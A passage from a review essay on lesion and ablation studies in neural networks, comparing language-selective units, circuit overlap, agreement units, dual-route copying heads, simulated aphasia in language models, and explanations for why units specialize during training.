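Here "intact" is the whole model's preference on the original input, "altered" is its preference for the same answer on the altered input, and "circuit" is its preference on the original input when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the altered one. In their example, the model reads "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two" and prefers "trults" to "trult" by 3.51. With the numbers reversed, that preference is −2.41. The circuit value is 3.29, so faithfulness is 5.70 / 5.92, or 96%, well above the required 85%.

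Han's experiment, an ordinary lesion, tests whether the chosen neurons are necessary, whereas Hanna's tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A set of units can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another way to do the task.

The circuits for form tasks overlapped little, but some of the functional circuits overlapped much more. The circuits for recalling a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43, and those for the three tasks that require tracking people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27.

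Differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be, though. The average circuit for gendered pronouns contains 0.40% of a model's connections, and the one for category membership contains 4.75%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.40 / 4.75, or 0.08. Han and colleagues avoid this problem because their lists for a given model are all the same length.

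Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found includes all of the model's feed-forward parts. Most of the connections that all the circuits share run from one feed-forward part to another, at every depth of the network. They call this an "MLP backbone", after the multi-layer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward part. Excluding it at least halved the circuits' size, but the typical overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

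They also checked whether the functional circuits overlapped with the circuits for form tasks merely because all the questions were in English. For Llama-3-8B, they rewrote the functional tasks to contain almost no language. The war question, for example, became "1842 < 18", which the model had to complete to make a larger number. The overlap stayed low but above zero.

Running a circuit on other tasks separated the two groups better. Like form circuits, functional circuits did better on tasks from their own group, typically recovering 14% of the performance. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five form tasks fell into one cluster. The separation became clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole attention heads and feed-forward parts instead of connections, and clearer still with the individual numbers that these parts output.

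### Why Hanna and colleagues are more cautious

Hanna and colleagues compare their models with the brain's language network. According to the neuroscience they cite, this network responds to all kinds of language in the same way. A model's counterpart to it should therefore appear in the circuit of every form task and in no functional circuit. Their results instead fit a pool of parts that form tasks use in various combinations. More than one circuit may be able to do some of these tasks.

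In neuroscience, degeneracy means that several circuits can produce the same behaviour. Hanna and colleagues point out that this counts against modules. If a module is a part that is both necessary and sufficient for a task, then a second sufficient circuit means that neither is necessary. Earlier work found something similar in language models. When experimenters ablated the parts that usually perform a task, other parts that had at first seemed irrelevant to it took over.

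Han's results may also be a sign of backup neurons, since silencing neurons did much less damage than giving them misleading values. Backup neurons would produce that difference because they can replace missing information more easily than they can override false information. But misleading values would also do more damage without any backup, so the comparison can't settle whether backup neurons were involved.

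The experiment by Hanna and colleagues also has limits. It has ten main tasks and leaves out social reasoning, because models of this size do it poorly. The models scored between 86% and 100% on the form tasks, but their accuracy varied more on the functional tasks, and OLMo 7B named the right object in a box only 42% of the time. A circuit for an ability that the model barely has may be a poor guide to how a more capable model would do the task.

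The results of the two studies are closer than their conclusions. In Han's data, two language tasks have an average overlap of 9.9%, so they share less than a fifth of their top neurons. That is lower than the 15% that Hanna and colleagues consider too low for a single language network. The studies do differ in the overlap between language and everything else, which is 1.0% for Han's neurons and 11% for Hanna's connections. Han and colleagues emphasise that language tasks overlap ten times as much with each other as with everything else, while Hanna and colleagues emphasise that language tasks would overlap heavily with each other if there were a real language network.

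The coarser units probably contribute to this difference. Hanna's main analysis treats each feed-forward part as a single component, although it contains tens of thousands of hidden neurons in models of the size that Han and colleagues used. Two tasks can therefore use the same connection to a feed-forward part but different neurons within it. Even Hanna's finest analysis counts a feed-forward part's output values, not the hidden neurons that produce them. The difference could also come from the size of the models, Han's use of instruction-tuned models, or the choice of language tasks, since five variations on singular and plural are more likely to share neurons than five different kinds of linguistic knowledge. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

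### Three different kinds of language lesion

Neither of these studies removed the language-selective units that AlKhamissi and colleagues had found, and the three experiments differ at nearly every step.

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of models lesioned | Up to 13 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion | 2 to 8 billion |
| What they selected | Entries of the vector that leaves a block | Hidden feed-forward neurons | Connections between heads and feed-forward parts |
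| Contrast used to select | Sentences and strings of non-words | Two inputs with different right answers | Two inputs with different right answers |
| What they changed | Set the selected units to zero | Gave the selected neurons their values on the altered input | Gave everything outside the selection its values on the altered input |
| Abilities tested after the language lesion | Language | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Form and functional tasks |

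The choice of contrast matters most. Han's contrast picks out neurons that make the model favour one word form over another. Like Hanna's, it tends to exclude units that help with any ordinary text, which are the units AlKhamissi's localizer is meant to find.

The lesions also differ in the kind of unit they change. The 1% lesion in Llama-3-8B and the 0.1% lesion in Mistral-Small-24B both happen to change 1,311 units. In Mistral, these are hidden neurons, out of about 1.3 million, and each makes one small contribution to the vectors. In Llama, they are entries in the vectors themselves, out of 131,072. Every earlier block has contributed to these entries, and some may be outliers.

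These differences are enough to explain why one lesion made a model produce fragments and the other left it able to reason, so the two results do not conflict. Ablating Han's neurons spared reasoning, but ablating the units that the sentence localizer selects may not.

Model size alone is unlikely to explain why the localizers for mathematics and for reasoning about other minds did poorly. Jamaa and colleagues tested these localizers on models of up to 90 billion parameters, well within Han's range of model sizes, and got no better results.

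An experiment that combined the two designs could show whether the sentence localizer finds units specific to language. It would select units with the localizer in one of Han's six models, replace their activity with averages to avoid outliers, and run all 46 tasks. If the model could still do arithmetic in digits but failed at grammar, the units would be specific to language in a way that AlKhamissi's experiment could not test. If it failed at every task, the units would be ones it needs to process any input.

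## Selective losses within language

Han and colleagues treated language as a single domain and compared it with reasoning. People with aphasia can lose one part of language, such as grammar, and keep much of the rest, so researchers have looked for similarly selective losses inside language models. The clearest dissociation is between copying text token by token and copying it by meaning. Studies of grammar, word repetition and simulated aphasia have mostly found weaker patterns or have not made the comparison needed to show a double dissociation.

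### Agreement in a recurrent network

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) builds on work from 2019 in which Lakretz and others lesioned a recurrent model with two layers of 650 units. The model had learned only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

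The researchers tested whether the network could make a verb agree with its subject when another noun came between them. In "The boy near the cars smiles", the verb must match "boy" although "cars" is closer to it. They removed each of the network's 1,300 units, one at a time. Two of these lesions lowered accuracy towards chance, and no other lesion had a comparable effect. Removing one of the two units impaired agreement only when the subject was singular, and removing the other impaired it only when the subject was plural.

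Neither lesion affected agreement over short distances, as in "The boy gracefully smiles". Many other units also carry grammatical number, but they switch to the number of each new noun or verb, so they help only when no noun or verb with a different number comes between the subject and its verb. This is a single dissociation, with long-distance agreement lost and short-distance agreement spared. Long-distance agreement is the harder task and might break more easily under any damage, but then many of the other 1,298 lesions should have impaired it too. Impairing only short-distance agreement would require removing a signal that many units share, which removing one unit at a time can't do.

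The singular and plural units form a double dissociation, because ablating either one impairs performance on sentences that ablating the other spares. The dissociation is very narrow, since both units have the same function, one for singular and the other for plural.

Lakretz and colleagues used the lesion results to predict how an intact network would behave. If only two units store a subject's number over a distance, the network should be unable to store the numbers of two subjects at once. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the outer pair is "boys" and "know", and the inner pair is "father" and "watches". The network should get the number of the outer verb right and that of the inner verb wrong.

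They tested this prediction on a network trained on Italian, in which they had again found a sparse mechanism for agreement. When both subject-verb pairs spanned a long distance, the network handled the outer verb but scored below chance on the inner one. Italian speakers also made more errors on inner verbs, but stayed above chance. Because the lesions led to a correct prediction about an undamaged network, the usual worry that lesions create unnatural states is much weaker here.

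### Sixty-seven kinds of grammatical error

Kryvosheieva and colleagues covered a much wider range of grammar, using all 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. They studied seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each model and set, they used their localizer to compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in half of the pairs and select the top 1% of block-output units. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half.

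Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points after random lesions of the same size. Much of the effect comes from Gemma, which lost 21 points, and Mistral, which lost 12.7. The other five models lost an average of 3.9 points.

The researchers then measured the overlap between the lists of units for different sets, meaning the share of one list that also appears in another. Two random lists would overlap by 1%. The table gives the average overlap for the three kinds of agreement in the benchmark.

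| Kind of agreement | With sets of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With the rest of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the books are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the girl ... herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Different kinds of agreement therefore share units, but few other linguistic categories showed as much overlap among their sets. The lists for two sets about quantifiers, words such as "every" and "most", overlapped by only 2.1%, less than their 3.0% overlap with sets from other categories. No unit appeared in the lists for all 67 sets, and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, appeared in 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose units for syntax.

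This supports the suggestion that the choice of tasks helps explain why Han and colleagues found a coherent language domain and Hanna and colleagues did not. Han's language tasks mostly test agreement, and agreement tasks seem to share more units than tasks for other parts of grammar. The support is indirect, however, because the three studies counted different kinds of units.

Some agreement units may respond to any word that doesn't fit its sentence. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. The units that separated the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because the units for different kinds of agreement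 overlap somewhat more than that. But 13.3% is also higher than the overlap between agreement units and units for the rest of grammar.

The experiment doesn't show a dissociation, because the researchers tested each lesion only on the kind of sentence they had used to choose it. They say that further interventions are needed to establish how much the shared units matter for agreement. The obvious one is to make all 67 lesions and test each on the other 66 sets, which gives 4,422 combinations. If different kinds of agreement rely on shared units, removing the subject-verb units should harm performance on determiner-noun agreement more than on quantifiers.

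Agreement units also overlap across languages. In Gemma, the agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by 10.0% on average, and those for Chinese by 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more subject-verb agreement units (rank correlation 0.46). Serbo-Croatian and Czech overlapped the most, at 71.8%, and some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared no units.

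In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified weights in six multilingual models that were important for English, Chinese and French alike, and weights that were important for only one of the three. They zeroed the top 1% of each group, then used the models' internal states to predict the brain activity of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

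Removing the weights shared across languages lowered the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60% and ruined one model's ability to predict text. Removing weights specific to one language mainly weakened the predictions for native speakers of that language. This crossed pattern concerns how well a model's states predict brain activity, and doesn't establish that a model lost the ability to process French while keeping the ability to process English.

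### Repeating real and invented words

After brain damage, some patients repeat real words better than invented ones, and others make errors that suggest damage to their store of known words. Neuropsychologists explain this with two routes for repeating a word. One retrieves the word from long-term memory, and the other converts it sound by sound, which also works for words the person has never heard.

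In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues examined whether a network would develop the two routes without any built-in division. They trained a recurrent network on the 30,000 most frequent English words. One part read a word's sounds in order and the other reproduced them. The network learned every training word and correctly repeated 97% of the invented words in the test, such as "quab" and "curroxima".

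They then removed one unit at a time and tested each of the 128 damaged networks on 800 real and 400 invented words. If the network had two routes, some lesions should have harmed real words more and others invented words more. No lesion clearly harmed real words more, and all of them harmed both kinds about equally or invented words slightly more. Most damaged networks made errors on fewer than 20% of words. The most harmful lesion, of unit 49, caused errors on up to 80% of both kinds of word because the network stopped before the end of the word.

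Dager and colleagues describe the result as a single dissociation or possibly no clear dissociation. The second description is safer because the difficulty confound predicts a small excess of errors on invented words, which were already harder for the intact network.

Dager and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't rule out two routes. A route that depends on many units could survive the loss of any one. The test is also better at detecting damage to sound-by-sound conversion than damage to the store of known words. A network that can convert sounds one by one can repeat real words that way too, so a lesion to its store of known words might cause no errors. Detecting such a lesion requires a task that sound-by-sound conversion can't solve.

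### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used translation to look for two copying routes in transformers. Earlier research had found induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model repeat text. For example, if "waxwing" appears in a text as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", then when "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely to come next. Feucht and colleagues proposed that other heads copy the meaning of the whole word.

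The researchers scored every attention head in four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. Each prompt contained a run of random tokens, a name several tokens long, and the same run again, so the name should come next. In an altered prompt, they replaced everything in the first half, which left nothing to copy. They ran the altered prompt but gave one head at a time the activity it had on the original prompt, at the last random token before the name was due. A head received a high concept score if this raised the probability of the name's second token, which the model would not need until the following step. Such a head probably carries information about more than the next token. For the token score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the token due next.

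Concept scores and token scores were high in mostly different heads, though some heads scored highly on both. In three models, heads with high concept scores tended to have low token scores, and in the fourth the two scores were unrelated.

The researchers tested the heads by giving the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the first. In another version, both lists contained the same random tokens. They ablated the top heads in each ranking by replacing each head's activity with its average over 1,024 documents. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

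| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Impaired | Spared |
| Exact copies of random tokens | Spared | Impaired |
| Exact copies of English words | Spared | Spared |

This is a double dissociation that passes the stricter test, since each lesion largely spares the task that the other impairs. The last row also fits the two-route account. A model can copy an English word either token by token or by its meaning, so removing both sets of heads should impair its copying of English words.

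The result for the concept heads is stronger than the one for the token heads. Feucht and colleagues chose the concept heads because they helped to copy names, and removing them impaired translation, a different task. They chose the token heads because they helped to copy random tokens, so it is unsurprising that this copying failed without them. The informative finding is that the model could still translate after the token heads were removed.

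Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results to Llama-2-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, the effect of removing token heads was less clear. The separation was weaker, though still present, when every word was a single token. In that case, copying a token and copying a word are nearly the same operation, and token heads may help with both.

Feucht and colleagues also removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads and asked the model to copy whole sentences. It often paraphrased them instead. For example, it changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". The researchers compare this with deep dyslexia and cite a patient who read CANARY as "parrot". They chose 32 heads because removing that many produced paraphrases without stopping the model from copying altogether, so the examples show the effect at its clearest.

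Another experiment swapped activity between prompts instead of removing it. When the researchers replaced the activity of 80 concept heads in a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt with their activity in a Spanish-to-Italian prompt, the model translated the word from the Spanish prompt into Chinese. The same swap in the task heads, a different set that earlier research had linked to recognising a prompt's task, changed the output language but kept the word. The two groups of heads therefore affect the choice of word and the choice of language respectively. Ablating the task heads harmed every kind of list except exact copies, as expected if the model can no longer identify which kind of list to produce.

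### Simulated aphasia

Researchers who simulate aphasia start with a patient's whole set of symptoms, usually those of Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and look for network damage that reproduces them.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, from January 2026, claims to have produced both types in two related models: OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each OLMoE layer has 64 alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and activates eight of them for each token. The researchers further trained copies of each model on patient transcripts, with 313 samples for Broca's aphasia and 63 for Wernicke's. They ranked neurons or experts by the size of their weights multiplied by the changes that this training called for, then ablated the top-ranked ones in the original models.

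They measured the damage with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a single number from 0 to 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a loss of about one point was enough for a diagnosis.

A single total score can show that one lesion does more damage than another, but not that two lesions impair different abilities. In OLMo, the scores for the Broca and Wernicke lesions converged as the lesions grew. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster. Neither result is a double dissociation, which would require separate scores for different abilities, such as grammar and meaning.

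The other evidence for distinct types is also weak. A classifier trained on patients' speech recognised the intended type in 80% to 95% of outputs, but those outputs came from models trained to imitate patients, before any lesion. For the lesioned models, the researchers show answers to one question, "How are you today?" With its Wernicke units lesioned, OLMo replied, "You are not an AI model," which is off-topic but is only one answer. The method also assumes that losing the units most involved in learning to imitate a patient would produce the patient's symptoms, and there is no obvious reason for this to be true.

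In May 2026, Roll and colleagues compared lesioned models with patients in more detail. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check for 21 symptoms in the lesioned models' outputs and in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. Of the 112,426 outputs from lesioned models, they kept one for each combination of lesion and prompt. The lesions produced all 21 symptoms, but at very different rates from patients.

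| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Both columns include undamaged language, since a sixth of the AphasiaBank texts came from speakers without aphasia and about a fifth of the model texts came from intact models. Removing those texts would not close gaps as large as the one for word-finding. The gap for repetition loops is less reliable, because the models always output the most probable next token, which makes loops more common.

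The symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. Speech therapists labelled 561 of the texts by hand, 306 human and 255 model. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, with a correlation above 0.2, compared with three pairs in the model texts. Rules for recognising the classical types of aphasia matched 50 of the human texts and none of the model texts. When Roll and colleagues looked specifically for resemblances, they did find that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, so a study that reports only the best matches could give the impression that language breaks down in the same way in models and patients.

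Roll and colleagues compared lesions to attention and feed-forward units. Feed-forward lesions led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention lesions led relatively more often to problems with fluency and the sounds of words, as they appear in text. This leans towards a crossed pattern, but the largest shift they report for any symptom after feed-forward lesions is 2.2 percentage points, and both kinds of lesion caused symptoms in more than half of the answers. The difference is reliable, but it is one of degree, and neither lesion removed one ability while sparing another.

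Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Lesions to the earliest layers caused the most grammatical errors, such as missing function words, while false starts and sound-like errors peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions in the last 30% had almost no effect. Models further trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms overall, but in similar proportions.

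### Lesions tuned to produce a syndrome

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, searches for lesions that make a model's output resemble a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts to recognise healthy speech and several types of aphasia. They added a category for the gibberish that damaged models often produce, which experts don't regard as aphasic.

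The search uses one prompt, such as a request to tell the story of Cinderella. It removes each attention head in turn and ranks the heads by how closely the resulting answer resembles the target type. It then removes heads in that order until the classifier gives the target type a probability above 50%, and restores any heads not needed to keep it there. After the search removed 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat, the model's story included "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this answer an 89% probability of being Broca's aphasia. Across 11 models, the search reached its target in 54 of 66 attempts. In seven of the models, methods that chose lesions from statistics of patients' speech succeeded in at most 10 of 42 attempts.

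The Broca and Wernicke lesions overlapped substantially. The researchers compared 13 pairs, each consisting of one Broca and one Wernicke lesion found in the same model with the same prompt. Together, the pairs shared 517 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance. In a typical pair, 54% of the smaller lesion's heads were also in the larger one. If removing a single head made the answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made it more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

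A successful search shows that the model's answer can resemble Broca's aphasia when certain heads are removed. It doesn't show that those heads perform the function that patients with Broca's aphasia have lost. The search kept whatever moved the answer towards the target, so any successful search produces this resemblance. Choosing and testing a lesion on the same items creates the same problem, but it is more serious here because the search can combine hundreds of heads in an enormous number of ways.

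The selective deficits mostly disappeared on prompts other than the ones that had produced them. The researchers gave the lesioned models another storytelling or instruction task and five further prompts for connected text, and only one of the 184 scored answers showed the targeted type of aphasia. The lesions still impaired language and knowledge broadly. The lesioned models typically answered four of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition correctly, compared with 8.5 when intact. On multiple-choice questions about world facts and history, the probability of the right answer typically fell to about 41% of its former value.

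In most lesions, restoring any one head was usually enough to end the resemblance to aphasia, so the resemblance depended on the particular combination of missing heads. After a head was restored, the answer tended to become gibberish rather than healthy speech.

The researchers had more success with steering, which adds a direction to an intact model's internal state instead of removing anything. They obtained each direction by subtracting the model's average state on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average state on patients' transcripts. Experts labelled answers to prompts that had not been used to choose the settings. They judged 44 of 76 answers Broca-like with Broca steering, compared with 13 of 77 with Wernicke steering. They judged 44 of 77 answers Wernicke-like with Wernicke steering, compared with 9 of 76 with Broca steering. Steering separated the two types, although the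 two directions are very similar. But steering adds a style of speech that the model has learned to represent, so a crossed result in style does not show which parts the model needs for grammar or meaning.

The heads shared by the two lesions are more informative than the successful searches, because no search aimed to make the lesions overlap. This overlap is evidence against separate sets of heads supporting the two kinds of speech. It doesn't establish that one common system supports both, since heads that matter for any fluent story would tend to appear in every lesion that spoils a story. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two Broca lesions found with different prompts. If these shared no more heads than a Broca and a Wernicke lesion do, the choice of syndrome would make little difference to which heads the search removes.

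A second useful control would be a target with no clinical meaning, such as the style of a sports commentator. If the search reached that target as often as it reached Broca's aphasia, its success with the aphasia would reflect how flexible the search is, not how the model organises language. The paraphrasing that Feucht and colleagues saw is better evidence on this point because they chose heads for their role in copying random tokens, which did not favour a model that keeps the meaning of a sentence and loses its exact words.

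## What in training makes units specialize

Ablating units shows what a trained network depends on, but not how that dependence arose. Researchers have offered four explanations for why units specialize without being designed to. Two tasks may need different features, so that one set of units cannot serve both well. Using separate units may keep computations from interfering with one another. Some kinds of input may be so distinctive that they gain their own units whatever the task. Or the network may have too few units or connections for every part to do everything. More than one explanation could apply to the same network, and they lead to different predictions about when specialization should fail to appear.

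### Tasks that need different features

Training adjusts each unit to reduce the errors on all tasks at once. If the features that identify people are of little use for naming objects, a unit that mixes the two kinds of feature helps neither task much, and errors fall further when some units specialize in faces and others in objects. In vision, the main evidence that the two tasks need different features is that those learned by Dobs and colleagues' face network worked poorly for objects, and vice versa.

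Speech may contain a similar conflict. "Cats" and "cast" each add one sound to "cat", so they are equally close to it in pronunciation, but only "cats" is close to it in meaning. In *A tale of two lexica*, Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on 883 words spoken by ten synthetic voices. One network learned to turn the sound of a word into a description of how a speaker articulates it. Another learned to list the three-word phrases containing the word, which stand in for its meaning. A third learned both tasks. The researchers then grouped the words by the activity they caused in each network's hidden units, and compared the groups with the words' first sounds and grammatical categories. The articulation network's groups matched the grammatical categories poorly, and the meaning network's groups matched the first sounds poorly. The combined network did worse than the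 specialists.

The combined network may have been less accurate than the specialists because the tasks conflicted or because it had too few units. It had 512 hidden units, the same as each specialist, but had to learn 1,819 outputs instead of 812 or 1,007. In contrast, the combined network of Dobs and colleagues divided its filters between the tasks and nearly matched the specialists. A conflict between tasks can therefore lower accuracy, divide the units, or perhaps do some of both.

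If units specialize because tasks conflict, tasks that need the same features should not divide a network. In *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016) argue that faces and objects sometimes need the same features. They started from a study of 256 people, in which skill with faces and skill with objects were almost unrelated among people with little experience of the objects. Among the most experienced, one skill accounted for 59% of the variance in the other. The researchers modeled each person with a small network, which had more hidden units if the person scored higher on the face test and trained on a greater variety of object images if the person reported more experience with objects. Each network learned to tell apart ten people, and then also ten car models, ten species of butterfly and ten kinds of leaf.

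As in people, the link between face and object recognition in the networks grew with experience. It did not grow when the networks only had to tell cars from butterflies and leaves, and not one car model from another. Wang and colleagues conclude that faces and objects do not compete for units when the task is to tell similar things apart, because the same features are useful for both.

However, a network with more hidden units might do better on both people and cars even if it kept separate units for each, so lesions are needed to settle the question. If removing the units that matter most for faces made the network worse at recognizing car models but not at telling cars from leaves, the division would follow the features that each task needs. If the units for faces were as separate from those for car models as from those for broad categories, that would be evidence against the conflict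 explanation.

### Units for computations that several tasks share

Networks that learn many tasks offer a broader test, because some of the tasks overlap. In a 2019 experiment, a recurrent network of 256 units learned 20 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of animals, such as remembering a direction or deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. An input specified the task on each trial. Grouping units by how much their activity varied across the stimuli of each task gave about 15 clusters, which were lesioned one at a time. Lesioning one cluster impaired tasks in which the network had to respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Lesioning a second impaired decisions about one of two input channels, and lesioning a third impaired decisions about the other, which has the form of a double dissociation.

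Units in this experiment tended to serve a process that several tasks had in common, and one cluster was active both when the network held a value in memory and when it compared two stimuli. Han and colleagues cite the experiment as one in which groups of neurons are each active during a single task, but the clusters were broader than that.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied how networks share computations between tasks. In two of their tasks, the network had to remember a direction and then respond, towards it in one task and away from it in the other. A network that learned both tasks stored the direction of the response in a ring of stable states. Activity that reaches a point on the ring stays there, so each point can represent one direction. Activity moved to different places in the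 two tasks while the stimulus was on, but both tasks then used the same ring. In networks that learned 15 tasks, lesioning clusters of units impaired the tasks that used the corresponding computation.

These results fit the conflict explanation if the conflict is between computations. Both tasks require the same computation to remember a direction, so training creates no pressure to learn it separately for each. The results also suggest why ablating units chosen using one task so often harms related tasks, as happened with the arithmetic and code tasks in language models.

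Conflict does not determine whether individual units specialize in particular computations, though. The 2019 experiment included 256 networks with different designs, all trained on the same tasks, so any conflicts between the tasks were the same. The strongest influence on the number of clusters was the activation function, which turns a unit's input into its activity. Among networks that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of those with softplus or the rectifier, whose output can grow without limit, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or a version of tanh without negative values, both of which level off, had two clusters, the fewest the clustering method could return.

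Saha and colleagues found the same contrast when they lesioned units in softplus and tanh networks, but they could still separate the tasks in the tanh networks by removing directions spread over many units. The tasks may therefore determine what a network separates, and the activation function may determine whether that separation lines up with individual units. Driscoll and colleagues also found clusters of units when activity could only be positive. This restriction is probably not enough to produce clusters, because the version of tanh without negative values produced few of them in the earlier experiment.

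### Protection from interference

Neuroscientists have often explained specialization in the brain by the need to save energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less when it activates only a few neurons for each kind of task. Han and colleagues argue that specialization does not require this need, because their language models specialized without it. A language model's training objective does not reward keeping neurons inactive.

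The 2019 experiment also supports them. Some of its networks were trained with a penalty on activity, which works somewhat like a penalty on energy use. The strength of the penalty varied between networks, but the penalty changed the number of clusters much less than the choice of activation function did.

Han and colleagues instead propose that interference makes units specialize, and they describe two forms of it. The first occurs while a model processes text. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to parse the sentence, eliminate suspects by deduction, work out a motive and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons carried all of this information at once, the signals could interfere with each other. The second occurs during learning. Each training step changes weights to improve the current prediction, so if arithmetic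 and social reasoning depend on the same weights, a step that improves one can damage the other. Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks can lose an old skill in this way when they learn a new one.

Interference differs from conflict between features because two computations that could use the same units at different times might still need separate units if they have to run at the same time.

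Units can specialize even when a network doesn't need to run the specialized computations at the same time. The network of Dobs and colleagues received one image at a time and gave one answer, and the 20-task network did one task per trial, yet both specialized. Needing to run several computations at once could still contribute to specialization in language models, where one passage may call for several abilities.

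When the 20-task networks learned their tasks one after another, using a technique that helps a network keep old skills while it learns new ones, their units became more mixed, with single units taking part in several tasks. The interference account seems to predict sharper specialization here, because learning in sequence carries the greatest risk of overwriting old skills. But the technique itself protects those skills, which could remove the need for separate units.

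Han and colleagues did not vary the amount of interference in training, so their results show that specialization arises without an energy penalty, but not what causes it. The weak separation they found in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, would follow from any explanation that involves learning the tasks. A more direct experiment would train models on text that differs only in how often physical and social reasoning occur in the same passage. If the two abilities were just as separate when they never occurred together in the text, simultaneous processing would not be the cause.

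Han and colleagues also take the similarity between models and brains as a sign of a general principle, as biologists do with the echolocation that bats and whales evolved independently. The analogy is imperfect, because language models learn from text that people wrote. That text may carry traces of how human abilities divide, and a model could pick up the division from them.

### Kinds of image that stand out

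Explanations based on conflict and interference assume that a network is trained on several tasks. Prince and colleagues trained a network on only one, telling each photograph from every other, and it still developed separate units for faces, bodies, scenes and words. They attribute this to the training images, which they call the network's visual diet. A kind of image that looks unlike the rest takes up a separate region in the layer's shared code. A network trained only on faces would instead use all its units to tell faces apart.

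Units selective for the four categories also appeared in a network trained with another method that uses no labels, although fewer of them were for bodies. They appeared as well in a network trained to sort images into 1,000 labelled categories. Selective units tended to make up a larger share of later layers and to have stronger preferences there.

Prince and colleagues infer from the units that the four categories must have unusually distinctive images. This explanation needs a measure of distinctiveness that doesn't depend on counting the units. The closest thing to one comes from untrained networks.

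### Face units before training

Song and colleagues had reported face-selective units in a network with shuffled weights. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, then tested AlexNet with random weights. They showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. About 20 would pass the researchers' threshold by chance.

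The face units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, which suggests that they do not simply detect eyes or patches of skin. A simple classifier given only the face units' activity could tell faces from other images almost as well as one given the entire layer's activity. A classifier given only the units selective for other things, such as flowers or horns, did about equally well, so the face units were sufficient but not necessary for detecting faces in this small set of images.

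Baek and colleagues also showed the untrained networks the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and found selective units for 39 of them. They scored each of these 39 by how tightly its images clustered in the layer's activity and how far they lay from other images. Categories with higher scores had more selective units (correlation 0.59). This supports the idea that distinctive categories gain units, even before any learning. But the score comes from the same layer as the units, so it is only partly independent of them. A measure taken from the images themselves would be a better test.

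Prince and colleagues repeated their search in an untrained AlexNet and found less evidence of specialized units. In the first fully connected layer, 14.6% of units passed the test for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units' preferences were about half as strong, with an average *t*-score of 6.6 against 13.4. Most importantly, their preferences did not carry over to the second set of images, while the trained units' preferences did.

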